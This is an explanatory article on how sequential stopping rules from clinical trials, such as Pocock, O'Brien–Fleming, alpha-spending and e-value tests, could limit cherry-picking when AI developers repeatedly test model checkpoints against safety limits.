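# Can sequential stopping rules limit cherry-picking in repeated AI safety tests?

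## How do AI developers test a model repeatedly, and where can selection enter?

Developers of large AI models test each model many times before they release it. They save copies during training, test some of them, change the training in response and test again. If they can also choose when to stop or which results to show, an unsafe model has many chances to look safe. Medical researchers faced a similar problem, because a useless drug had many chances to look effective if a trial's sponsor could check the data at any time and stop when the results looked good. They adopted sequential stopping rules, which are fixed before the results come in and determine when testing ends and which results count as a pass. Whether these rules suit AI depends on what changes between one test and the next.

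A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts in small steps. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Training usually runs in stages. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, lists pre-training on a large, broad dataset, mid-training to improve particular knowledge and skills, and post-training on worked examples and reward signals. (Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.) Many developers also keep a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. One product name can therefore cover dozens of sets of weights.

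Developers run two broad kinds of test on these checkpoints. Capability tests measure what the model can do, either in ordinary work such as programming or in dangerous skills. OpenAI tested its new models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and the best model answered 55.5% correctly, compared with an average of 22.1% for 36 human virologists (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Safety tests measure what the model tends to do, such as whether it refuses a harmful request. xAI gives its model several thousand policy-breaking prompts in six languages, and a separate model grades whether each answer helped. Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.00 on these prompts, to two decimal places, and 0.30 on AgentHarm, a set of explicitly malicious tasks for AI agents.

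Whether a high or low score benefits the developer depends on the test. A high score in programming helps to sell the model. A high score in virology may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release, so a low score is more convenient. A low rate of harmful answers is convenient too. A developer that reports the highest of several scores is therefore not always choosing the one that benefits it most.

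### One test of one model

Suppose a developer wants to release a model only if fewer than 10% of its answers to some class of risky prompts are harmful. The developer draws 1,000 such prompts, collects one answer to each and counts the harmful ones.

A model's true rate of harmful answers is the rate it would show over an unlimited supply of prompts of this class. Developers can't observe this rate directly, so they estimate it from the 1,000 prompts. The estimate will be slightly off, because a different draw of prompts would have produced different answers. The standard error is the typical size of this error, and for a true rate *p* and *n* prompts it equals the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. At the 10% limit, this is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% will therefore score between 9% and 11% about two times in three, so a score of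 9.5% is weak evidence that the model is below the limit.

To decide how low a score must be to pass, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the claim that the tester assumes until the data make it hard to believe. In a release test, which a model must pass before deployment, the sensible null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, meaning here that its true rate is 10% or more. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. A false positive means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Here, that means an unsafe model passes, so it can also be called a "false pass". The significance level is the highest probability of a false positive that the tester will accept, commonly 5%. The test is one-sided because only an unusually low score counts as evidence of safety.

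For a one-sided 5% test the score has to lie 1.645 standard errors below the limit. The pass mark is therefore 10 − 1.645 × 0.95, or about 8.4%. On 1,000 prompts the model passes with 84 harmful answers or fewer. The chance of that depends steeply on the true rate:

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 7% | 96% |
| 8% | 70% |
| 9% | 27% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 11% | 0.4% |

The 5% is a worst case, which applies to a model exactly at the limit. A model at 11% passes a single test about once in 250 tries, so a badly unsafe model will hardly ever pass by luck unless it gets a great many chances. The test can also fail safe models. Its power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false, which here is the probability that a safe model passes. Power is very high for a model at 7%, but only 27% for a model at 9%, which still meets the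 developer's standard.

A developer with a 9% model thus has a legitimate reason to want more testing. With 4,000 prompts instead of 1,000, the standard error halves to 0.47 points, the pass mark rises to about 9.2%, and the same model passes a little over two times in three. This is fine if the developer chose 4,000 prompts in advance, but it introduces selection if the developer adds prompts only because the model did not pass with the first 1,000.

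The example simplifies real testing in several ways. The formula for the standard error assumes that the prompts are independent. Test writers often build many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one of them tends to fail on the others, so the real uncertainty is larger. The grader also makes mistakes. And a limit such as 10% has meaning only for a particular set of prompts, because the same model can have very different failure rates on different sets. OpenAI built one of its test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. On the prompts about sexual content in that set, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, produced disallowed output about 5% of the time. When OpenAI instead simulated the model's replies to a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it estimated that 0.07% contained disallowed sexual content.

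Developers also don't usually base a release on one pass mark. For example, Anthropic had set benchmark thresholds below which it could easily rule out a dangerous level of skill at automating AI research. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the model roughly reached them. Anthropic then ruled out the dangerous level mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of its own employees. A stopping rule for the benchmark would not have governed that decision. The 10% example is still useful because it isolates the part of the decision that statistics can constrain.

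### What developers report about their checkpoints

The developers' own documents fairly consistently attribute published scores to the final checkpoint by default. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, states that results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. Anthropic also says that it tested multiple snapshots throughout training, and that it based its final judgement of risk on the release candidate, the version it proposes to deploy, together with the trend in the snapshots before it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, uses nearly identical wording, so this looks like a standing practice. xAI likewise reports that it evaluated the safety of Grok 4.20 throughout training and that its results are for the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise.

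Anthropic begins its risk findings for Mythos 5.1 by stating that all the evaluations in the section ran on the final snapshot. A few pages later, it contradicts this by explaining that several scores on biological and chemical tests came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. It had a good reason to use the earlier snapshot, because the final model refuses some questions about weapons and a refusal would count as a lack of knowledge.

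For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with full safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. It found that different snapshots were strong in different fields, some in biology and chemistry, others in hacking or autonomous work. Most of the published results are for the deployed model, but for many of the dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic reports "whichever snapshot scored highest". This openly disclosed selection is cautious, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how dangerous the model is, which makes it harder to conclude that the model is below the threshold. Using the same procedure on a refusal test, and presenting the best snapshot's score as the released model's, would be cherry-picking.

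Outside testers often see a different checkpoint from the one the public gets. xAI gave third parties an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals and look for deceptive behaviour. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, examined two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without the usual refusals, and OpenAI reports the scores of the strongest configurations. Early access gives the testers time to find problems and the developer time to fix them. However, the outsiders' results then describe a model that nobody will use, so someone has to argue that the later changes did not matter.

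OpenAI also uses tests to control access to models well before release. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now requires new alignment evaluations, which check whether a model stays within the limits its developers set, before staff may use models like GPT-6 Astra. It then restricts their use for a period before making them broadly available inside the company. To check that a fix has lasted, OpenAI retests the model against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals) found in earlier rounds of testing. For one set of jailbreak tests, it gives 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts in that set come from an attacking model that was not used to produce the training data, which guards against a model that has merely learned the test.

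Developers do report formal significance tests in these documents, though not for release decisions like the one in the 10% example. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared the simulated rate of disallowed content in each category with the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The null hypothesis was that the two models were equally bad, and OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. At that level, up to one in ten categories with no real change will show a "significant" change by chance. OpenAI found two significant changes, a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in disallowed responses on mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. A loose standard is defensible for raising alarms, since a false alarm usually leads only to some extra investigation. In a test used to approve models, an equally loose standard would produce more false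 passes.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice expects developers to test models during training. The code is an optional way to meet duties under the AI Act, and providers may show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission notes that the safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. That chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. Signatories may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or other criteria, but they must describe and justify their choice in a written framework. They must also carry out a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

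If that assessment finds the risk unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again from the beginning. The measure sets no limit on the number of rounds. This repetition is reasonable, because a developer should fix a dangerous model even if retesting it complicates the statistics.

A long record of tests during training is not evidence of cherry-picking. Frequent testing can reveal a dangerous skill months before release, while there is still time to secure the weights or change course, and it shows trends that a single final test would miss. A company that tested only once, at the end, could control its error rates easily but would be taking a foolish risk with its staff and systems. Whether selection enters depends on which decisions the developer bases on the results.

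Reporting the score of the "final snapshot" rules out publishing a better-behaved checkpoint's score under the released model's name. But selection can still enter when the developer decides which checkpoint will be final. If a training schedule determined that choice, the final score is an ordinary estimate. If the developer tried several candidates and kept the one with the best safety score, that score accurately records the test result but overstates how safely the model will behave, because luck helped that candidate get the best score.

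### Stopping, retesting and publishing

Cherry-picking can enter a testing programme at three places, and they call for different remedies.

A developer can stop collecting data on one model when the score looks good. In the 10% example, suppose the developer pauses after 500 prompts, where the pass mark for an ordinary 5% test is about 7.8%. If the model scores below that, the developer declares a pass; otherwise, the developer continues to 1,000 prompts and applies the usual mark of 8.4%. Each test alone has a false-pass rate of about 5%, but a model at the limit gets two chances to pass, so its overall false-pass rate is about 8%. More pauses would raise that rate further unless the developer used stricter marks that divided the total allowed chance of a false pass, called the error budget, among the tests.

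A developer can also retrain and retest until some version passes. After each failure, the developer adjusts the training and tests the new version on 1,000 fresh prompts. In the worst case, the adjustments achieve nothing and every version has a true rate of exactly 10%. Each version then has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Selection enters because the developer releases whichever version passes, even though each test is sound on its own.

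A developer can also run many tests and publish only the favourable results. The tests may differ in their prompts, graders or model settings, and these details can change the results. When Anthropic updated its version of SecureBio's virology test in 2026, it scored two older models on both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59, so their order flipped. Anthropic published both sets of scores and does not regard the differences as meaningful. A developer that published only one set could have picked the ranking it preferred without readers knowing. How often developers leave results out is a separate and harder question.

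These three kinds of selection can combine. A developer might train five versions, pause testing twice on each, and publish one table for the version that passed. Even if every number in that table is correct, a reader would see one test of one model with at most 1,000 prompts and calculate a false-pass rate of 5%, which is far too low.

Selection can enter without bad faith. An engineer who gets an alarming score will reasonably look for a bug in the grader, and may find one, but has less reason to look after a reassuring score. Over many tests, this bias in what gets corrected makes the results look better. There is some evidence of developers working against it. In the weeks after the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a better detector of cheating over its results and lowered several of its own published scores. On BrowseComp, a test of how well a model searches the web, the highest single-agent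 score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The corrections were tiny, and they went against the company's commercial interest. However, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, and the headline figure was already the best of several.

Stopping early and retesting are easy to confuse, because in both the developer tests, dislikes the result and tests again. The terms "look" and "attempt" help distinguish them. A look is an analysis of the data gathered so far on one fixed model, after which testing may stop or continue. An attempt is a test of a new or changed version after the developer has tested an earlier one. Anthropic ran its agent tests several times on each snapshot of Opus 4.6 and so gathered more data on fixed models. Any pause to check the running score would have been a look. SecureBio's work on successive checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol spans more than one model, as does a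 developer's test of a version retrained after a failure.

Every look estimates the same true rate, and new data only make the estimate more precise. The 1,000 answers at the second look include the 500 from the first, so the two results tend to agree, which is why the combined false-pass rate in the example was 8% and not close to 10%. Each attempt, by contrast, has a new true rate. On fresh prompts, the errors of two attempts are independent, and the chances of a lucky pass build up faster.

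A new attempt can also pass because the developer has made the model safer, while another look at the same unsafe model can pass only by chance. Two developers could both record fail, fail, fail, pass. One began with a true rate of 14% and reduced it to 7% through three rounds of retraining. The other made three changes that had no effect, stayed at 10% throughout and passed the fourth test by luck. The first developer did what the European code asks for, and the second released an unsafe model. Readers cannot distinguish the two from the passes and failures alone. The scores help somewhat, since a fall from 14% to 7% is far larger than the standard error, but a developer whose true rate falls from 10% to 9% will have much the same scores as one whose rate does not change.

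Drug trials mostly involve repeated looks at accumulating data, and the drug stays the same from the first patient to the last. For this simpler situation, statisticians worked out how to take several looks without raising the overall rate of false positives.

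## How does a group sequential test keep its error rate across several looks?

Medical researchers look at trial results early because waiting can harm patients. One trial in France and the United States compared the drug AZT with a placebo for preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The investigators planned to study 636 mother-and-infant pairs. By the time they knew the HIV status of 363 babies, 13 in the AZT group had the virus, compared with 40 in the placebo group. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides, puts the gap at 4.03 standard errors. A gap that large would hardly ever occur by chance in a single test, and continuing the trial would have meant giving more mothers a placebo.

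AI developers have a less pressing reason to look early, which is to save computing time and sometimes expert graders' time. If a model is clearly below the limit after 400 prompts, they don't need to run another 600.

In a group sequential test, the tester plans the looks in advance and sets a stricter pass mark at each one than a single-look test would use, so that the total probability of a false pass stays within the allowed error rate. Stata's *Introduction to group sequential designs*, a software manual, traces the idea to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who devised a sequential test for weapons in 1943. Wald's method checks the data after every observation. That is rarely practical in a clinical trial, so statisticians developed versions that analyse the data in groups.

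### How repeated looks inflate the error

In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how the error rate grows when a researcher applies an ordinary test repeatedly as data accumulate. The figures below, reproduced in the University of Washington slides, are for a two-sided 5% test, which counts a surprising result in either direction as a positive. The last column shows the worst case, where the tests share no data.

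| Number of tests | False positives, equally spaced looks | False positives, independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

The middle column rises more slowly than the last one, but it still approaches 100% as the number of looks grows, so a researcher who kept collecting data and testing it indefinitely would eventually declare any useless drug effective.

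The release test in the 10% example is one-sided, so these figures don't apply to it directly. A two-sided 5% test allows a 2.5% error rate in each direction. In the *gsDesign Technical Manual*, which documents a widely used package for designing trials, Keaven Anderson calculates that five unadjusted looks raise a one-sided 2.5% error rate to 7.1%, half of the 14.2% in the table. The same calculation can be done for a one-sided 5% test in which the developer checks the score after every 200 prompts and applies the ordinary 5% mark each time. A model exactly at the limit then has a 5% chance of having passed by the first look, 8% by the second, 10% by the third, 12% by the fourth and about 13% by the fifth.

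Each look adds less to the overall error rate than the one before, because later looks mostly re-examine data that did not produce a pass earlier. In Anderson's calculation, the five looks add 2.5, 1.7, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8 percentage points.

### Why overlapping data allow a milder correction

To set stricter marks, the tester needs to know how closely the results of different looks agree. A model exactly at the limit is expected to give 0.1*n* harmful answers in *n* prompts. A model's lead is how far its actual number falls below this. For example, a model with 15 harmful answers in 200 prompts has a lead of 5, because the expected number is 20.

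Each answer adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the variance of the lead, so the lead's standard deviation after *n* prompts is √(0.09*n*). Dividing the lead by this standard deviation gives the test statistic *Z*, which is how many standard errors the score is below the limit. The ordinary one-sided 5% test passes the model when *Z* is at least 1.645.

With a few hundred prompts, *Z* roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The values of *Z* at successive looks also have a joint normal distribution, which means that the correlations between them determine the probability of any pattern of passes and failures. The correlations are easy to derive. The lead at look *j* equals the lead at an earlier look *i* plus whatever the model gained or lost on the prompts in between. Those later answers are independent of the earlier ones, so the covariance of the two leads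 is just the variance of the earlier one, 0.09*n*ᵢ. Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

corr(*Z*ᵢ, *Z*ⱼ) = 0.09*n*ᵢ / √(0.09*n*ᵢ × 0.09*n*ⱼ) = √(*n*ᵢ/*n*ⱼ)

If a test has five looks, one after every 200 prompts, the results at the first and second looks have a correlation of √(200/400), or 0.71. The correlation is 0.89 between the fourth and fifth looks, which share 800 prompts, but only 0.45 between the first and last. The overall error rate therefore depends on the spacing of the looks as well as their number. In an extreme example from the University of Washington slides, a researcher looks after 10 observations and again after 10,000. The two results are almost independent, so the error rate of a 5% test rises to nearly 9.75%, the worst case for two looks.

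The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error budget equally, so each of five looks gets 1%. This always keeps the total within 5%, because the chance of a false pass on at least one look can't exceed the sum of the chances for each look. But the sum counts some false passes more than once, since a model that would pass by luck at 800 prompts would often pass at 1,000 too. The true total for five looks at 1% each is only about 3%. A tester who accounts for the correlation between looks can therefore use a less strict pass mark at every look and still stay within 5%.

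The same formula works for comparisons of averages, proportions and survival times if the tester measures progress in statistical information, the inverse of the estimate's variance. For independent prompts, information is proportional to their number. Prompts built from one template each add less information, so the marks have to reflect that. The developer should also shuffle the prompts before starting, because otherwise the first look might cover only the easiest topics, and successive looks would no longer estimate the same rate.

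### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming marks

Many sets of thresholds keep the overall error rate at 5%. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same critical value of *Z* at every look. For a one-sided 5% test with five equally spaced looks, the University of Washington table gives 2.122. This means testing at 1.69% each time, compared with 1% if the 5% is split equally among the looks. The critical value rises with the number of looks, from 1.875 for two to 2.270 for ten.

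Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the critical value start high and fall in proportion to 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of the look. Most published constants for five looks are for a one-sided 2.5% test, where the critical value falls from 4.56 to 2.04. Solving the same equation for 5% gives values that fall from about 3.92 to about 1.75.

These critical values take the place of 1.645 in the pass-mark calculation. At the first look the standard error is 2.12 percentage points, so Pocock's mark is 10 − 2.122 × 2.12, or 5.5%. The five looks work out as follows:

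| Prompts so far | Ordinary 5% mark | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 7.5% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 600 | 8.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| 800 | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.4% | 8.0% | 8.3% |

The O'Brien–Fleming marks are easier to understand as counts than as percentages. The model passes with at most 3 harmful answers at the first look, or at most 23, 43, 63 and 83 at the later ones. A model exactly at the limit would be expected to give 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so passing always requires at least 17 fewer harmful answers than expected. A gap that large is very unusual after 200 prompts and much less so after 1,000.

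Because O'Brien–Fleming requires the same lead at every look, a model that misses the mark at one look can pass at the next only by extending its lead. An older rule, which the University of Washington slides call Haybittle–Peto, doesn't guarantee this. It tests at 0.1% at every interim look and leaves the rest of the error budget, here 4.6%, for the end. Suppose a model has given 56 harmful answers to 800 prompts. Its score of 7.0% is above the interim mark of about 6.7%, so it doesn't pass yet. It then gives 27 harmful answers to the last 200 prompts, a rate of 13.5%, and passes with 83 out of 1,000, even though the last batch was its worst.

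The two sets of marks suit different models. A model with a true rate of 5% would pass at Pocock's first look more than half the time. Under O'Brien–Fleming, it would pass at the first look less than 1% of the time, but its chance of passing by the second look would be nearly 80%. A model with a true rate of 8% would probably need most of the prompts under either rule, so O'Brien–Fleming's more lenient final mark helps it.

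Zhang's *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* compares how much data different designs need for five looks, a two-sided 5% test and 90% power. A Pocock design needs up to 21% more data than a single test with the same power, but it uses only 68% of the single test's data on average when the treatment works as well as the planners hoped. An O'Brien–Fleming design needs up to 3% more, and uses 75% on average in the same case. Applied roughly to a 1,000-prompt test, this means planning for a maximum of about 1,200 prompts under Pocock and 1,030 under O'Brien–Fleming. A developer who keeps the maximum at 1,000 loses some power instead, so a few more safe models fail.

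Clinical researchers tend to prefer O'Brien–Fleming, and according to the Washington slides Pocock himself recommends against using his procedure. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ham, Jasin and Zhao, 2026) gives a reason to question this preference. It uses a computer search to find the critical values that minimise the expected sample size. In its simulations, these values needed 25–35% less data on average than O'Brien–Fleming but only 5–10% less than Pocock, and they typically used much of the error budget early. However, these savings arise when the treatment works. Zhang points out that most trials have failed to show a significant difference, and in those trials O'Brien–Fleming's lower maximum sample size matters more.

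For a release test, the choice depends on how many candidates the developer expects to be well below the limit. One medical argument for strict early marks is that the first patients may not be representative. This argument is weaker for AI tests, because a developer can shuffle the prompts. A related argument, that staff may not yet understand the protocol early in a trial, applies better to AI tests, because a faulty grader is most likely to go unnoticed in the first batch. A model that passes early will also tend to have a score that makes it look safer than it is, which is a separate problem from false passes.

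### Spending the budget when the schedule slips

Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming both assumed a known number of equally spaced looks, but real schedules slip. In a clinical trial, the monitoring board meets on a set date regardless of how many patients have finished treatment. In an AI safety test, a failure in the grading software may delay a look until 500 prompts have been run.

Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983. In their method the tester fixes in advance an alpha-spending function, which gives the cumulative share of the error budget that may be used by each stage of data collection. Let *t* be the fraction of the planned maximum data collected so far, and let *A*(*t*) be the amount of error used by then. The function never decreases. It starts at *A*(0) = 0 and ends at *A*(1) = α, the whole budget. The most popular choice for a one-sided test behaves much like O'Brien–Fleming:

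*A*(*t*) = 2 × [1 − Φ(*z* / √*t*)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. For a 5% budget, *z* is 1.960. A different function, *A*(*t*) = α × ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*), behaves much like Pocock. In the running example, the two functions release the budget at these rates:

| Prompts so far | *t* | O'Brien–Fleming type | Pocock type |
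|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.001% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0.19% | 2.6% |
| 600 | 0.6 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 800 | 0.8 | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The tester sets the marks one at a time. The first critical value, *c*₁, is the one that a model at the limit reaches with probability *A*(*t*₁). For the second look, the tester finds the *c*₂ that makes the probability of missing the first mark and then reaching the second equal to the newly released amount:

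P(*Z*₁ < *c*₁ and *Z*₂ ≥ *c*₂) = *A*(*t*₂) − *A*(*t*₁)

Later looks follow the same pattern, and software does the integration. By the final look, the error probabilities allotted to the looks add up to *A*(1), which equals α, regardless of when the earlier looks took place.

The University of Washington slides give the example of a survival trial that will end after 200 deaths, with a one-sided error budget of 2.5%. The looks fall after 58, 110 and 200 deaths, and the planners didn't need to know the first two numbers in advance. By those looks the function has released 0.003%, 0.25% and 2.5%, and the critical values are 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. In the AI example, suppose the first look happens after 200 prompts as planned, but the second slips from 400 to 500. The pass mark for the second look then rises from about 5.7% to about 6.6%, because by 500 prompts the function has released more of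 the budget and the standard error is smaller.

The online textbook chapter *Early Stopping* explains that the tester must choose the maximum sample size in advance, because *t* is a fraction of it, but need not choose the number of looks. A developer whose model scores 8.6% after all 1,000 prompts has used the whole budget. Adding another 500 prompts would be unplanned testing, even if the developer drew a new spending curve to cover them.

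The times of the looks must also not depend on the results. Suppose the developer has seen the score after 200 prompts and can take the next look after either 300 or 500. The function gives a valid mark for each schedule, but its guarantee holds only on average over every score the model might have had at 200. A developer who already knows that score can pick the more favourable schedule. If the model is narrowly short of a pass, an early look leaves fewer prompts for its luck to even out, and if it is far behind, a late look gives it more prompts to catch up. Choosing this way produces more false passes than either schedule would on its own. More blatantly, a developer could check the running score after every answer and declare an official look whenever it fell below the current mark, which would mean taking hundreds of looks while correcting for only a few.

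According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson emphasised in 1974 that a trial's protocol should specify both the number and the timing of the looks. Lan and DeMets relaxed the requirement to list exact times, but choosing times based on the score is still unsafe. In clinical trials, an outside board of three to nine experts usually sees the interim results and the study team does not, so the team can't easily time a look to suit the data. A developer that watches its own test scores as they come in doesn't have this safeguard.

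### Stopping a test that is bound to fail

The marks described so far let a good model pass early. A tester can also add futility marks, which end the test when a pass has become unlikely. Suppose a model has given 66 harmful answers to the first 600 prompts, a rate of 11%. To pass the final O'Brien–Fleming mark of 83, it could give at most 17 more in the remaining 400. Even if its true rate were 7%, it would have only about a 2% chance of doing so, so the developer may as well stop the test and work on the model.

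Stopping for futility means failing the model, so it can't produce a false pass. It can prevent a few, because some models at the limit would have recovered by luck. Designers may therefore relax the pass marks slightly, but this makes the futility marks binding. If the tester ignores one and continues, the error rate can exceed the level allowed. With non-binding marks, the designer calculates the pass marks as if nobody would stop for futility, so the tester may stop or continue freely. According to Stata, this requires a slightly larger sample.

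Anderson reports that regulators often demand non-binding futility marks, which the tester may ignore without exceeding the error limit. In the gsDesign package's default design, which has three looks and a one-sided error limit of 2.5%, the actual error rate is 2.33% if the tester obeys the futility marks and 2.5% if the tester ignores them. The maximum sample is 7% larger than a single test's. But the trial stops on average after 62% of the single test's sample if the treatment has no effect, and after 79% if it works as well as hoped.

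Non-binding marks look like the better choice for AI release tests. A developer under pressure to launch will sometimes want to finish a test that is going badly, and the test's false-pass guarantee should still hold if the developer continues. If the developer instead stops, retrains the model and starts again, the new test is another attempt that the old test's marks don't cover.

### Group sequential tests of AI models

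*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM Research, applied this method to AI models. It used recorded answers from a public leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The full set had about 14,400 questions from six datasets, covering subjects such as diagrams, text in images and college-level problems. The researchers replayed the answers in batches, starting with 600 and adding 100 at a time, and used Pocock boundaries from the gsDesign package to decide when to stop. Because the answers already existed, the researchers could compare the result at each early stop with the result on the full set.

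The method saved many questions when a rough estimate was enough. Estimating a model's score to within ±2.5 points with 95% confidence took about a fifth of the questions, and ±1.5 points took about half. The researchers also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. The method usually saved at least 60% of the questions when two models differed by more than 2 points, but typically needed all of them when the gap was less than 1.2 points. It separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%. That comparison favours the sequential method somewhat, since it could use all 14,400 questions for a difficult pair. The method's main advantage is that the tester doesn't have to guess in advance which pairs will be difficult.

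The experiment closest to a developer's work is about choosing checkpoints. Training can produce hundreds of candidates, and testing them all fully is wasteful. The researchers used the leaderboard models as stand-ins for checkpoints. They discarded models that scored below 60 points and stopped testing the others once their scores were known to within 2 points. This took 30% of the questions needed for full testing and removed 86 models early. Without the 60-point cut, it took 50%. It is hard to judge how much of the saving comes from the cut, because elsewhere the paper reports that the same 2-point precision takes around 30% of the questions with no cut.

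These tests measured ability, and an error meant ranking a model wrongly. A developer that screened checkpoints for safety in the same way would also need to correct for the number of checkpoints. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that comparing many models requires such a correction, but they omit it for simplicity. Pocock's boundary corrects only for repeated looks within a single comparison. One of their experiments ranks five models through 20 comparisons. If the five were equally good and each comparison had a 5% error rate, the tester should expect about one false difference per ranking. Similarly, if 200 checkpoints were all exactly at a safety limit, about ten would pass at the same error rate, even if the developer corrected perfectly for repeated looks at each one.

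The paper also states that a user can in principle stop for any reason and keep the statistical guarantees, but it lists a fixed number of looks among the method's assumptions. The two statements are compatible if "stop" means ending the test at one of the planned looks. If a tester runs out of money after the third of five looks, with no mark crossed, the test has failed to show that the model is safe, but it has not produced a false pass. Stopping at any planned look also keeps the guarantee for confidence intervals that use Pocock's larger critical value, because there is a 95% probability that the intervals at all the planned looks contain the true score.

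A group sequential test can exceed its stated error rate if the tester decides along the way how many looks to take. Suppose a developer plans five looks with Pocock's value of 2.122, sees no pass at 1,000 prompts, and continues for five more batches of 200 with the same value. The false-pass rate rises from 5% to about 7% and keeps rising with every further look. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) describes the same restriction in medicine, where the formal guarantee of a group sequential design covers only the monitoring framework specified in advance. A developer who can't commit to a maximum sample needs a test built for unplanned stopping.

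## Can the error rate hold if the tester stops whenever it likes?

An ordinary 5% test, repeated without limit as data accumulate, will eventually pass a model that is exactly at the safety limit. Statisticians call this sampling to a foregone conclusion. It happens because looks that are far enough apart are almost independent. Each hundredfold increase in the data gives the model an almost fresh 5% chance of passing, and a tester with unlimited prompts has unlimited chances. (A model well above the limit is less likely to benefit, because more data pull its score away from the mark.)

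Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of two groups with no real difference between them, with 100 looks at the data in each study. The ordinary 5% test found a difference in 37.6% of the studies. A test based on e-values, which does not require the looks to be scheduled, did so in 2.2%.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

In an anytime-valid test, the error rate holds no matter how often the tester checks the data or when they stop. Such a test is easiest to understand as a series of bets with imaginary money.

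Suppose a tester suspects that a coin favours heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The tester starts with £1 and before each flip stakes 40% of the current capital on heads at even odds, so heads multiplies the capital by 1.4 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. If the coin is fair, these multipliers average 1 and the tester can't expect to gain. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the capital tends to grow. After 40 flips with 28 heads, it is 1.4²⁸ × 0.6¹², or about £27.

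For a 5% test, the tester rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the capital reaches 1/0.05, or £20. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, states that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis is therefore at most 5%, whenever the tester stops.

Suppose 10,000 testers each start with £1, bet on flips of a fair coin and stop if they reach £20. They start with £10,000 in total, and because every bet is fair, their average total stays at £10,000. Nobody can stake more than they have, so nobody falls below zero. If more than 500 testers reached £20 on average, those testers alone would hold more than £10,000 on average, which is impossible. So on average, at most 5% can succeed. This limit holds even if some of the others give up early, take a break or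 keep flipping for years, because quitting a fair game doesn't raise anyone's average winnings.

The tester must choose each stake before seeing the flip, but may base it on all earlier flips. Staking everything each time would turn £1 into £32 after five heads in a row. A fair coin has a 1 in 32 chance of doing this, which is within the 5% limit. However, a single tail would leave the tester with nothing to bet.

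An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running series of such values, like the tester's capital, that gives an e-value whenever the tester stops.

### A release test without a schedule

The same approach works for the release test with a 10% limit on harmful answers. The tester bets that the true rate is 7%. A harmful answer has a probability of 7% under the bet and 10% at the limit, so it multiplies the tester's capital by 0.07/0.10, or 0.7. A harmless answer multiplies it by 0.93/0.90, or about 1.033. For a model exactly at the limit, the average multiplier is 0.10 × (0.07/0.10) + 0.90 × (0.93/0.90) = 1. For a worse model, the average is below 1, so the 5% guarantee covers every unsafe model.

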